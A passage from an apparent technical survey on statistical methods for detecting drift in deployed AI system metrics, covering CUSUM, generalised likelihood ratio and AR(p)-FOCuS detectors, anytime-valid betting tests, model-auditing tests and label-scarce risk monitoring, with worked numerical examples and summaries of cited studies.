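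The constant k should be half of d, the shift the operator most wants to detect. For independent normal values, the log-likelihood ratio between a shift of d and no shift changes by d(z_t - d/2) at each step. The CUSUM with k = d/2 adds up this evidence and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, a standard approximation gives an average run length of 938 steps without drift and an average delay of 10.3 steps after a rise of one standard deviation.

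These figures are for independent scores. If the operator applied the same CUSUM to the scores of the running example, the average run length without drift would be roughly a tenth as long, because an hour with high scores tends to be followed by several more.

### Autocorrelation in control charts

Industrial engineers have argued for decades about how to handle autocorrelated measurements. The documentation for the statistics package SAS describes three positions. Wheeler (1991) held that autocorrelation spoils a control chart's usual limits only when it is about 0.80 or more. Automatic process control uses autocorrelation to predict the process and continually adjusts the machine to keep the process on target. Alwan and Roberts (1988) recommended fitting a time-series model and charting its residuals.

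Wheeler's position is hard to defend for charts that estimate the standard deviation from the differences between neighbouring values, as is common. Neighbouring values in an autocorrelated series are similar, so the estimate is only √(1-φ) times the true standard deviation. At φ = 0.6, limits set at three estimated standard deviations are only 1.9 true standard deviations from the mean, and the chart gives a false signal in 5.8 per cent of hours instead of 0.27 per cent. Even at φ = 0.3, it does so in 1.2 per cent of hours.

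Automatic process control would require adjusting the AI system after every reading, which is rarely practical and would change the process being monitored. For a metric series, the practical options are to chart the residuals or to chart the original values with corrected limits.

### What a shift does to the residuals

Charting residuals makes the ordinary thresholds usable again but, as in the earlier rise from 5 to 6, the model absorbs most of a lasting shift. The residual of an AR(1) model with reference mean μ is

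r_t = (x_t - μ) - φ(x_(t-1) - μ)

and its average is zero before the change. Suppose the mean of the series jumps by δ. In the first hour, x_t is δ higher on average but x_(t-1) is not, so the average residual is δ. In every later hour both values are δ higher, and the average residual is

δ - φδ = (1-φ)δ

In the running example, this is 0.4δ. Apley and Shi (1999) called this pattern a fault signature. At φ = 0.9, only a tenth of the shift remains after the first hour.

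The simplest residual chart signals when a single residual lies more than three standard deviations from zero. If p_1 is its chance of catching the shift in the first hour and p_2 its chance in each later hour, the average time until the alarm is

1 + (1 - p_1)/p_2

The table applies this to a one-standard-deviation rise in the score. In all five rows, the chart raises a false alarm every 370 hours on average when there is no drift.

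| φ | Average residual in later hours, in residual standard deviations | Chance of an alarm in the first hour | Average time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.6 | 2.00 | 4% | 7 hours |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2% | 44 hours |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 3% | 83 hours |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 4% | 150 hours |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 24% | 223 hours |

At φ = 0.9, the chart has a fair chance of catching the jump at once. If it misses, the next alarm takes 292 hours on average, not much less than the 370 hours between false alarms. The overall average of 223 hours combines these two very different outcomes, so the full distribution of the waiting time is more informative. Wardell derived this distribution for residual charts under any AR(p) model in *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*.

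With correct limits, a chart of the original scores can detect a shift sooner than the residual chart. At φ = 0.6, a chart with limits at three true standard deviations would detect the same rise after roughly 60 hours, with slightly fewer false alarms. It is faster because the score stays a full standard deviation higher for as long as the shift lasts.

The type of change matters too. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* notes that in industrial processes, many disturbances pass through the same inertia as the ordinary fluctuations. One example is a rise in the constant c of the AR(1) model, which produces no large first residual. According to the article, a chart of the observations can be effective in such cases, but its success depends on how the process's inertia relates to the size of the disturbance.

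### Adding up the residuals

A CUSUM accumulates small deviations, so it can recover much of the sensitivity that the single-residual chart loses. For a rise of 1.25 points in the running example, the later residuals are 0.5 higher, so k should be half that, or 0.25. With h = 8.6, a CUSUM for increases has an average run length of about 1,000 hours without drift, and it detects the rise after about 28 hours.

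These figures were calculated as if the reference mean were known exactly, but it is estimated from 300 values and has a standard error of 0.14 points. If the estimate is 0.14 points too low, the residuals are on average 0.06 too high, and the average run length falls from 1,000 to about 510 hours. If it is 0.14 points too high, the average run length rises to about 2,100 hours. A CUSUM is especially sensitive to such errors because it accumulates them along with real shifts.

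The CUSUM also works best for one size of shift, and the operator rarely knows in advance how large the shift will be. If k is half of a large shift, the sum may never build up after a small one, while a small k delays the response to large shifts.

### Searching over every change time and size

The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, removes the need to choose a shift size. At every step, it finds the combination of change time and new mean that best fits the data. Capizzi and Masarotto (2007), in *Practical Design of Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data*, give two reasons for using it on autocorrelated series. It uses the changing response after a shift, and Apley and Shi showed that this allows it to outperform traditional residual charts. It also estimates when the change happened and how large it was.

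Fan and colleagues published a fast version of this test, AR(p)-FOCuS, in July 2026. In its simplest form it assumes that the reference mean is zero and the innovations have a variance of 1, which the operator can arrange by rescaling. It starts by whitening the series, which means replacing each value with its residual y_t from the reference model. It then gives each residual a weight for every candidate change time. The weight is the share of a shift that remains in the residual:

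v_1 = 1, and v_j = 1 - (φ_1 + ... + φ_(j-1)) for later residuals

From the residual number p+1 after the change onwards, the weight stays at 1 minus the sum of all p coefficients. For an AR(1) model with φ = 0.6, the weights are 1, 0.4, 0.4 and so on. If the change came just after time τ, twice the log-likelihood ratio for the best new mean is

LR = (Σ v_(t-τ) y_t)² / Σ v²_(t-τ)

with both sums running from τ+1 to the present. Suppose the five latest residuals are 1.4, 0.2, 0.9, -0.3 and 0.8, and the candidate change came just before them. The weighted sum is 1.4 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 2.04, and the sum of the squared weights is 1 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.64. LR is then 2.5, and the estimated shift is 2.04/1.64, or 1.24. The monitor repeats this for every other change time and signals if the largest LR exceeds its threshold.

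The weights preserve the evidence from the first residual as later residuals are added. At φ = 0.95, a jump of δ contributes about δ² to LR in the first hour. After ten hours, the weighted LR for the correct change time is still 1.02δ², while a search that weights all ten residuals equally gives only 0.21δ². At φ = 0.6, as in the running example, the ten-hour figures are 2.44δ² and 2.12δ², so the weights matter much less.

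### Why the search is fast

A direct search has to examine one more candidate change time at every step. After 10,000 observations, it maintains 10,000 candidates. The original FOCuS algorithm, which Romano and colleagues published in 2023 for independent data, starts from a recursion for one assumed new mean m:

LR_n(m) = max(0, LR_(n-1)(m)) + m(2y_n - m)

This is Page's CUSUM with k = m/2, apart from a constant factor. FOCuS solves the recursion for all values of m at once. Each candidate change time gives a quadratic curve in m, and the test statistic is the highest point on any of these curves.

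The algorithm can delete most candidates. A new observation adds the same term to the curves of all existing candidates, so the gap between any two of these curves never changes. A candidate that is not the best for any m will therefore never become the best. The algorithm checks the most recent candidates first and stops at the first one it keeps, since it would then keep all older ones too. On average, it needs only a few checks per step.

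With autocorrelation, a new observation affects the candidates unequally because the weights for the latest p change times are not yet constant. AR(p)-FOCuS keeps those p candidates separate and moves each one to the main list when its weights become constant. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, the average number of curves grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of observations and varied little with φ. For 10,000 observations, the natural logarithm is about 9, while the direct search requires 10,000 curves.

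This saving hardly matters for a single hourly metric, because a year produces only 8,760 values and an ordinary computer can check every possible change time directly. Pruning becomes useful when an operator monitors individual requests or thousands of metrics at once.

### Thresholds by simulation

Fan and colleagues set the threshold with the simulation method used earlier for the two-window test, including the re-estimated parameters, but in each simulation they record the largest value the statistic reaches during the monitoring period. The threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is the value that 5 per cent of these maxima exceed. In the running example, each simulation would contain 300 reference values and, for a 90-day horizon, 2,160 monitoring values.

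The number of simulations also affects how accurately the threshold is set. Fan and colleagues used 100 replications for each set of results. If they also used 100 to calibrate the threshold, it depends on only the five or six largest maxima, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 per cent. An operator should calibrate with several thousand simulations.

The version with an unknown starting mean estimates the level before the change from the stream itself. In the simulations, it detected changes much faster than the version with a fixed mean when the training period was shorter than the drift-free part of the stream, because it kept updating its estimate of the old level. However, it can only detect a change within the stream, so it would miss a shift on the day of release, when every value would already be at the new level. An operator can check for such a shift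 by feeding the 300 reference values into the monitor first.

### What the simulations found

Fan and colleagues compared three detectors: FOCuS on the original values, FOCuS on the whitened values with equal weights, and AR(p)-FOCuS. Each series had 10,000 points and a shift of 5 innovation standard deviations after point 5,000. Some series followed AR(1) models with φ of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and others followed AR(2) and AR(3) models. They set each detector's threshold by simulation to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent over the whole series.

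With known AR parameters and weak autocorrelation, the three methods detected the shift about equally fast. AR(p)-FOCuS's advantage grew as autocorrelation increased. At φ = 0.2, the shift was 4.9 standard deviations of the series, so any reasonable method would find it quickly. At φ = 0.95, the same shift was only 1.6 standard deviations, which is harder to detect.

The advantage disappeared when strong autocorrelation was combined with a short training period, probably because small errors in φ become large relative errors in 1-φ. With 300 training values and a true φ of 0.95, the standard error of φ is about 0.02, while 1-φ is only 0.05. An estimate of 0.93 would make the long-run variance look about half its true size, and the simulated threshold has to be high enough to allow for such errors. In the running example, φ is 0.6, the standard error is 0.05 and 1-φ is 0.4, so having only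 300 reference values is less of a problem.

Using an AR model on independent data also makes shifts harder to detect. Fan and colleagues assumed values of φ from 0 to 0.9 for series with no autocorrelation. The detection rate for a shift of half a standard deviation fell to nearly zero even at moderate values of φ, while the rate for a shift of 5 standard deviations stayed high even at 0.9. Operators looking for small drifts therefore benefit most from a long reference.

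### Thousands of detections without known changes

Fan and colleagues also ran the three detectors on three series of performance measurements from telecommunications equipment, each with about 800,000 observations. The detectors learned the AR model from 1,000 observations and used a threshold meant to allow a 1 per cent chance of any false alarm in a million observations. The detectors started again after each alarm.

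| Series | FOCuS on original values | FOCuS on whitened values | AR(p)-FOCuS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 889 | 3,100 | 4,030 |
| 2 | 813 | 2,672 | 2,697 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 2,519 | 2,890 |

AR(p)-FOCuS was also faster than FOCuS applied to the original values on the changes that both detected. Its average delay was 1.9 observations versus 29.3 in series 1, 1.4 versus 5.8 in series 2, and 6.4 versus 42.0 in series 3. FOCuS on the original values often missed the end of short disturbances, in which the level drops and soon recovers.

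Nobody knows when the equipment changed, so more detections do not prove greater accuracy. Almost all 4,030 detections in series 1 would be genuine if the simulated threshold were right, but it is right only if an AR model with normal innovations, fitted to 1,000 observations, describes ordinary behaviour throughout the other 799,000. This could easily be false, for example if network traffic is noisier at busy times. A single innovation of seven standard deviations would probably be enough to trigger an alarm. The delays are also uncertain, because Fan and colleagues took the earlier of the two detectors' estimated change times as the true one.

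Even if every detection were real, an operator might not want an alarm for each one. In series 1, AR(p)-FOCuS signalled a change about once every 200 observations. At that rate, an hourly metric would produce an alarm about every eight days, and many of the changes would reverse before anyone could respond. A better test for an AI system would insert shifts of known size into a recorded metric series, then count how many are detected and how many alarms occur in the unaltered stretches.

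### Monitoring without an end date

A threshold for a fixed horizon expires with the horizon. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) developed schemes that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. Aue and colleagues extended this approach to ARMA models, which add weighted past innovations to an AR model. After m reference values and k monitoring values, their detector for the mean is

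D(k) = (sum of the k monitoring residuals) - (k/m) × (sum of the m reference residuals)

The monitor signals when D(k), ignoring its sign, exceeds

c × s × √m × (1 + k/m) × (k/(m+k))^γ

where s is the standard deviation of the reference residuals. The operator chooses γ between 0 and 1/2, and the constant c depends on γ and the false-alarm rate. Larger values of γ make the limit lower in the early hours relative to later ones, which helps to detect changes soon after release. Using residuals spares the operator from having to estimate the long-run variance.

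With γ = 0, the constant for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is 2.24. In the running example, the limit starts at 39 and grows by 0.13 an hour. A rise of 1.25 points adds 0.5 an hour to the sum, which triggers an alarm after about 100 hours if the rise is present from the start. If the rise begins 1,000 hours later, the limit has already reached 168, and the delay grows to about 450 hours. A rise of less than 0.32 points makes the sum grow more slowly than the limit, so on average the sum never reaches it.

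Aue and colleagues also study a version based on Page's CUSUM, which uses the largest difference between the current sum and any earlier one. They show theoretically that the two versions perform similarly after early changes and that Page's version performs better after later ones. They applied the methods to recordings of brain activity during an epileptic seizure and to IBM's share price, but not to metrics from an AI system.

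The table compares these approaches for a rise of 1.25 points in the running example. All four monitors test for changes in both directions. The first three have a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent over 90 days, assuming that the AR parameters are known exactly. The fourth, which has no end date, keeps that probability at 5 per cent however long it runs. All delays are approximate averages.

| Monitor | Delay if the rise comes at the start | Delay if it comes after 1,000 hours |
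|---|---|---|
| Chart of single residuals | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| CUSUM of residuals, tuned to this rise | 65 hours | 65 hours |
| GLR over all change times and sizes | 75 hours | 75 hours |
| Scheme without an end date, γ = 0 | 100 hours | 450 hours |

The GLR takes only about ten hours longer to detect the shift than a CUSUM tuned to its true size, a delay worth accepting to avoid having to guess that size. The chart of single residuals is poorly suited to this purpose because the strict limit on false alarms raises its threshold to 4.2 standard deviations, and residuals that average 0.5 too high rarely reach it.

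### Five standard detectors on language-model metrics

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, industry and other fields. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* applied standard detectors to language models. It used five:

- the CUSUM
- the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM
- an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives recent values more weight
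- the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which signals when an error rate rises well above its lowest earlier level
- ADWIN, which compares the older and newer parts of a window and adjusts the window's length.

The detectors received the average of each metric's latest 20 values, updated at every step. The metrics included accuracy, consistency (agreement between repeated answers), stability (similarity of the reasoning in repeated attempts), and coherence (absence of contradictions between reasoning steps).

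One experiment replayed completed sessions on short mathematics problems and, after 48 sessions, switched to a condition in which the models did worse. The best combination of detector and metric detected the switch in 6.7 per cent of cases, barely above the 5 per cent false-alarm target. The study set its thresholds on 2,000 permuted streams without a switch and checked them on another 2,000.

Such thresholds are valid only if the permutation preserves the correlations present in the monitored stream. Shuffling the sessions before computing the 20-value averages preserves the correlation that overlapping windows create, which shuffling the averages themselves would destroy. Both methods remove any lasting dependence between successive sessions. That is appropriate for this replay, because the sessions were separate problems that the analysis put in many different orders. For a live metric,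 the thresholds would be far too low, for the same reason that the permutation test fails on autocorrelated windows.

The other experiment used conversations of 100 turns in which the model had to keep track of a budget, an inventory or a similar record. The thresholds came from conversations of constant difficulty, with the turns in their original order. This preserves the dependence between turns, but it works only if the metric is stable in those conversations. When models had the full history, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within 20 turns, even at constant difficulty. Most configurations therefore had no accuracy threshold that met the false-alarm target. The other metrics detected at most 11 per cent of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

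Some metrics even appeared to improve as accuracy fell. For GPT-4o-mini, stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, so a monitor that checked only for declines in stability would not have raised an alarm.

When the models received a correct summary of the record instead of the full history, their accuracy no longer collapsed, which made the test of the detectors fairer. A CUSUM on average accuracy detected 6 of 18 scheduled changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. For Llama, a threshold rule on coherence signalled in 11 of the 18 conversations with changes and 6 of the 12 without. For Gemma, it signalled in 16 of the 18 with changes and 3 of the 12 without.

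This poor performance is partly due to the monitor's design. It needed 20 turns to fill the window and ignored the next 20 averages, so it could not signal before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later check removed this delay by running a CUSUM on the individual values, with the first 30 turns as the reference. On artificial streams with a shift of 0.3 at turn 31, this CUSUM signalled by turn 33 in 45 per cent of cases, while the original monitor never did. ADWIN never signalled because the code left out part of its threshold formula, but correcting this did not change the conclusions.

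The short streams were an even greater limitation. If accuracy starts at 0.8 and answers are independent, a single test on 20 turns has 80 per cent power only if accuracy falls by at least 0.24. Dividing the 5 per cent false-alarm rate among 67 successive looks raises the required fall to 0.38, which is more than any of the scheduled changes of 0.1 to 0.3.

Pooling conversations helps more than choosing another detector. Pooling six conversations at each turn reduces the smallest detectable fall from 0.38 to 0.15. When the study averaged accuracy over six conversations, the CUSUM detected all three types of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four pooled streams without a change, but four streams are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. An operator with thousands of conversations an hour can pool far more, but the pooled series will be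 autocorrelated, which separate test conversations are not.

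## Tests that stay valid at every look

Most of the monitors described so far take their threshold from a fitted model of the metric, so an inaccurate model can make the threshold wrong. A newer family of tests needs no model of how the metric fluctuates. Like the schemes without an end date, these tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if the operator checks the result every hour and decides each time whether to continue. Statisticians explain them as bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

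### A bet against the accepted level

Suppose the operator accepts a violation rate of up to p0 = 5 per cent. An imaginary gambler suspects that the rate is higher and starts with a wealth of 1. Before each hour, the gambler chooses a stake λ. Once the operator knows the hour's violation rate Y_t, the wealth becomes

W_t = W_(t-1) × [1 + λ(Y_t - p0)]

The stake can be anything from 0 to 1/p0, which is 20 here, so that an hour without violations cannot make the wealth negative. The monitor signals when the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent. With λ = 10, four hours might look like this:

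| Hour | Violation rate | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 9% | 1.4 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 8% | 1.3 | 1.97 |

At a steady 8 per cent, the wealth would grow by 30 per cent an hour and pass 20 in the twelfth hour, while at a steady 3 per cent it would shrink by 20 per cent an hour.

A short argument, which statisticians call Ville's inequality, shows why a threshold of 1/α is enough. Suppose that the expected value of Y_t is at most p0, whatever has happened so far. The expected factor is then at most 1 at every step, so no way of choosing the stakes can raise the expected wealth above 1. Let the gambler stop at the first alarm, or after T hours if there has been none. The expected wealth at that moment is still at most 1. It is at least 1/α in the histories with an alarm and never negative in the others, so

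(1/α) × P(alarm within T hours) ≤ 1

The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α. The bound does not depend on T, so it holds for 60 hours, a year or any longer period.

The wealth is an e-process. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) defines this as a non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 under every stopping rule if there is no drift. Its reciprocal works as a p-value at any time, so a wealth of 8 corresponds to p = 0.125.

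Most e-processes are likelihood ratios in another form, as *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) points out. If the gambler bets on single outputs, with Y_t equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a stake of 1.05 doubles the wealth after a violation and multiplies it by 0.947 after a clean output. The factors 2 and 0.947 are the likelihood ratios of a 10 per cent violation rate against a 5 per cent rate, 0.10/0.05 and 0.90/0.95.

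### What the bet assumes about dependence

The argument does not require independent values or a constant distribution. It requires that

E(Y_t | everything known before hour t) ≤ p0 for every t

*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) states that an e-process stays valid while the data-generating process adapts to the past only if it is a running product of factors that are each valid *given the past*. An autocorrelated metric can easily have a long-run average below p0 without meeting this condition.

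Suppose a system violates policy in 3 per cent of its outputs during calm periods and 8 per cent during bad spells. The spells last 12 hours on average and take up a fifth of the time, so the long-run rate is 4 per cent, below the p0 of 5 per cent. This process never changes, but within a spell, the past few hours make another hour at about 8 per cent likely, so the expected wealth grows by up to 30 per cent an hour. If each hour of a spell has the same chance of being its last, a monitor that starts at release will at some point raise a false alarm in about 20 per cent of deployments instead of 5 per cent.

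The alarm would be correct in one sense, since the violation rate was above 5 per cent for those hours. An operator who wants to hear about every long spell can use the test as it is, but the guarantee does not hold for one who wants to detect drift. The running example has the same problem, because its expected score, 2 + 0.6x_(t-1), exceeds the mean of 5 whenever the previous score did, which is half the time.

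### Repairing the bet for a correlated metric

The simplest fix is to raise p0. With p0 at 8 per cent, the guarantee holds for the system with spells, but the long-run rate could double from 4 to 8 per cent without the expected wealth ever growing. In the running example, the expected score has a standard deviation of 0.75, so it would rarely exceed 8 over 90 days. An operator who set p0 at a score of 8 would have no realistic chance of detecting a rise in the mean from 5 to 6.

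The second repair is to bet against the AR prediction instead of a fixed level. If r_t is the residual and the innovations are normal with variance σ², the factor

exp(λr_t - λ²σ²/2)

has an expected value of exactly 1 given the past, as long as there is no drift. If the score in the running example is 1.25 points higher from release, which adds 0.5 to the later residuals, a gambler with λ = 0.5 reaches a wealth of 20 after roughly 23 hours.

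This reintroduces the model that the bet was supposed to avoid. If the estimated reference mean is one standard error (0.14 points) too low, the expected factor is about 1.03 instead of 1, and the false-alarm probability roughly doubles. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) shows how to allow for unknown parameters. The numerator of its likelihood ratio is the likelihood obtained by predicting each value from earlier ones, and the denominator is the highest likelihood under any parameters without a change. If there is no change, the likelihood under the true parameters cannot exceed this maximum, so the ratio is never larger than it would be with the true parameters in the denominator. The paper proves this for independent data, but the same inequality holds for an AR model if the model is correct.

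This protection greatly reduces the test's power in short windows. By the approximation behind BIC, learning three parameters from 60 values lowers the log of the wealth by about 1.5 × ln 60, or 6.1. The two-window statistic of 10.13 in the running example raises it by only 5.1, so the wealth would end below 1. An alarm would require a statistic of at least 18, compared with 7.81 for the ordinary test at a fixed time.

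A third repair is to test on probe prompts that an auditor draws independently at random, so that users can't cause correlation by sending related requests. The expected result given the past is then the system's current failure rate on the whole set of probes, which is constant if the system has no slowly changing internal states. A routing fault that lasts for days would still raise the failure rate, and the wealth would grow during that time.

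An operator can also bet less often. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* updates its inference one cluster of related outcomes at a time, and a conversation or a day could serve as a cluster. In the running example, the averages of successive days have a correlation of only 0.04, but betting once a day would allow just two bets in the 60 deployment hours. *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026) instead develops continuous inference for dependent and even non-stationary series. Its guarantee is approximate and holds only for long series, because it relies on the long-run variance.

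### Sending the same prompts to two models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, bet on pairs of answers. The auditor sends each prompt to the approved model and the current model, and an automatic scorer rates both answers between 0 and 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier pairs, converts each score into a number g between -1/2 and 1/2. The training makes g high for the approved model and low for the current one, if their scores differ at all. Each pair multiplies the wealth by

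[1 + g(approved) - g(current)] / e^ε

The tolerance ε is the largest average difference in g that the auditor will accept. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so the bet remains unfavourable. The tolerance reduces the evidence with every prompt, and at ε = 0.076, the highest value in the experiments, it divides the wealth by about 2,000 every hundred prompts.

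The first experiments tested for any change in toxicity (ε = 0). Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each. Even for the versions of Llama 3 8B closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80 per cent of runs within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the test gave a false alarm in one of 72 runs. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts gave false alarms in four, but that difference is too small to show much. The repeated test probably gave few false alarms because both answers came from the same prompt, which makes the two sets of scores more alike than independent samples would be.

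In a further experiment, fine-tuning Llama 3 on each of five groups of harmless tasks made it more toxic. The most toxic version was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. With ε set to 0.0038, which is the distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings, the test detected the change in all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts.

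In the translation tests, detection depended heavily on the tolerance ε, which was set to the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. For the 8B Llama model, the examples raised the average translation score (BLEU) only from 0.168 to 0.177. When Aya-23-8B, which scores 0.297, replaced Llama, the test detected the change after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. For the 70B model, the examples raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, and the tolerance was eight times as large. When Aya-23-35B replaced that model, the test did not detect the change in any of ten runs, although the score rose by more than half, to 0.123.

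Choosing ε is also difficult because its unit has no everyday meaning. Richter and colleagues estimated it by training the network, and for some model pairs the estimate kept rising until they had used the whole dataset. The method needs continued access to the approved model, and it can miss rare, isolated changes such as backdoors. Its proof requires independent pairs. The experiments met this requirement by using random prompts and fixed models, so they did not test the method on a live metric whose bad results cluster in time.

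### When correct labels are scarce

Measuring many error rates requires human judgement, and an operator may get only a few labels an hour. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a monitor for labelled data. It computes an upper confidence limit for the pre-deployment error rate. After every new label, it computes a lower limit for the average error rate since deployment, and it signals when this lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance. The lower limits are simultaneously valid at all times, so continuous checking does not add false alarms.

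Using the upper limit instead of a fixed p0 accounts for uncertainty in the reference. A limit that assumes only that the values are independent and lie between 0 and 1 can be far above the observed average. For example, if 300 hourly rates average 5 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 12 per cent. Bounds that also use the small variance of such rates are much tighter.

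*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements true labels with predicted labels from another model. Its estimate is the predicted error rate on outputs without true labels, plus the average amount by which the predictions were too low on outputs with them. If the predicted error rate is 10 per cent on outputs without true labels, and 9 per cent on outputs with true labels, where the true rate is 12 per cent, the estimate is 10 + (12 - 9) = 13 per cent. The estimate is correct on average however inaccurate the labelling model is. A weight, set from past data only, reduces the influence of an inaccurate labelling model.

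In the main experiment, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step supplied one true label and 15 predicted ones. The questions became harder from step 200, and by step 280 the average error rate had passed the permitted level. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the purely supervised one at about step 530. Alarms came earlier with better labelling models, on average at step 509 with the weakest of five and step 450 with GPT-4.1. In an image-classification test, the new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the purely supervised one at about step 800, while a monitor without true labels never did.

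The gain is therefore modest, and these delays assume a generous limit on false alarms. By default, the method allows a false alarm in up to 25 per cent of deployments, with 20 of those percentage points allocated to the deployment data. Reducing the 20 points to 5 would nearly double the delay, according to the paper's approximate formula for a system that is harmful from the start.

A running average also reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose a system runs at 5 per cent for 2,000 hours and then at 8 per cent, with a tolerance of one percentage point. The average since release does not pass 6 per cent for another 1,000 hours, so even a perfect monitor would have to wait that long. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they want to detect persistent degradation. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), Timans, Verma and colleagues instead bet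 against violations of a risk limit at each moment, as in the example with p0.

Averaging makes the test less sensitive to bad spells, since calm hours offset them, but a bad spell right after release could still cause an alarm. Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee "assumption-free" because it makes no assumptions about the shift or the labelling model. But it does assume that the data points are independent, and their experiments do not test it on dependent data.

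### When nobody knows which metric will change

All these tests need a metric that someone chose in advance. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn one from the texts or images themselves. At each step it works as follows:

1. Guess from the past data when a change might have happened.
2. Train a classifier to tell the items after that point from the earlier ones.
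3. Score the next item with this classifier and subtract the average score of a calibration set of pre-change items. The difference is the return r_t.
4. Update the wealth, then include the new item in the past data.

The classifier may change at every step because it never uses an item before the bet on that item is placed. If there has been no drift, the new item should score no higher on average than the calibration items, however good the classifier is.

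A single bet that began at release would be nearly worthless by the time a late change arrived. In the running example, the bet on residuals loses about 12 per cent of its wealth in a typical hour without drift. If the mean rose after 1,000 hours, the gambler would need roughly another 1,000 to recover. Zhou and colleagues therefore start a new bet with a wealth of 1 at every step and add up the wealth of all of them:

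M_t = (1 + M_(t-1)) × (1 + λr_t)

The guarantee is weaker for the sum, which can eventually reach any threshold because new money keeps coming in. With an alarm at M_t = 1,000, the average run length without drift is at least 1,000 steps, but a false alarm will eventually occur. Even this guarantee fails when the data are correlated. In the example with bad spells, the same kind of sum on hourly rates, with p0 = 5 per cent and λ = 10, would raise a false alarm every 250 to 300 hours.

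The guarantee is also only approximate because the calibration set is finite. In simulations with independent data, the average run length fell short of its target only with ten calibration items and a target of 10,000 steps. The main experiments used 30 items. With a fixed classifier, the run lengths were far above target. This is probably only limited reassurance, because a calibration average that happens to be too high makes the monitor almost unable to signal, and a few such cases raise the mean run length.

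Zhou and colleagues compared monitors that learn against monitors that test a fixed direction. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52 to 88 per cent. The fastest practical monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, and the model soon proposed one about ambiance. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the correct change was slow, so knowing what will change does not help much if the numerical version of the description is poor. For bird photographs, combining the language-model approach with a classifier that used image embeddings worked best.

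The most realistic data came from an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors compared the drafts with the doctors' edits, using 300 rheumatology notes from the 60 days before a vendor's model update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the learning monitors detected the update sooner than the fixed ones. Of 72 questions selected by the language model, 46 concerned unnecessary content, such as whether the doctor had removed redundant text. On average, the answer was yes for 79 per cent of notes before the update and 60 per cent after. This matched the rheumatologists' view that the new drafts were more concise. A typical run of the language-model version cost about 14 dollars.

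For each run, Zhou and colleagues drew real notes at random from the two periods, which removes any dependence between neighbouring notes. Their theory also assumes independent observations. A live stream could produce more false alarms, because notes from one doctor's patients or one week's illnesses arrive together.

### Betting or an AR model

Betting on the residuals of a correct AR model is almost the same as using the likelihood ratio. The factor exp(0.5r_t - 0.125) from the running example is the likelihood ratio of a residual mean of 0.5 against zero, and the tuned CUSUM sums the logarithm of this factor. The table gives approximate delays for a rise of 1.25 points, assuming known AR parameters and a monitor that looks only for increases.

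| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Delay if the rise comes at the start | Delay if it comes after 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet on the residuals | 5% over all time | 23 hours | 1,000 hours |
| A new bet every hour, added up | average run length of at least 1,000 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| CUSUM of residuals | average run length of about 1,000 hours | 28 hours | 28 hours |

A likelihood-ratio test requires all the assumptions of the AR model to hold, while a betting test on a bounded metric requires only one inequality about the expected value. An auditor who draws the prompts can defend that inequality to a regulator or a sceptical vendor without arguing about the noise distribution.

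The AR model has two advantages. It accounts for ordinary persistence, and its alarm comes with estimates of what changed, which can include the mean, the persistence and the innovation variance. An alarm from the simple bet means only that the expected value probably exceeded p0 at some point, possibly during a period that has already ended. An alarm from Richter and colleagues' test means that the distribution of scores has moved by more than ε, which may be an improvement.

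The AR monitor is the better choice for an hourly metric from live traffic with an autocorrelation of 0.6, because the simple bet's assumption is known to be false there, while the AR model's assumptions can at least be tested on the reference. The bet is better suited to independently drawn probes, especially when someone outside the organisation has to trust the false-alarm rate. An operator who runs both should divide the permitted false-alarm probability between them, for example 2.5 per cent each.

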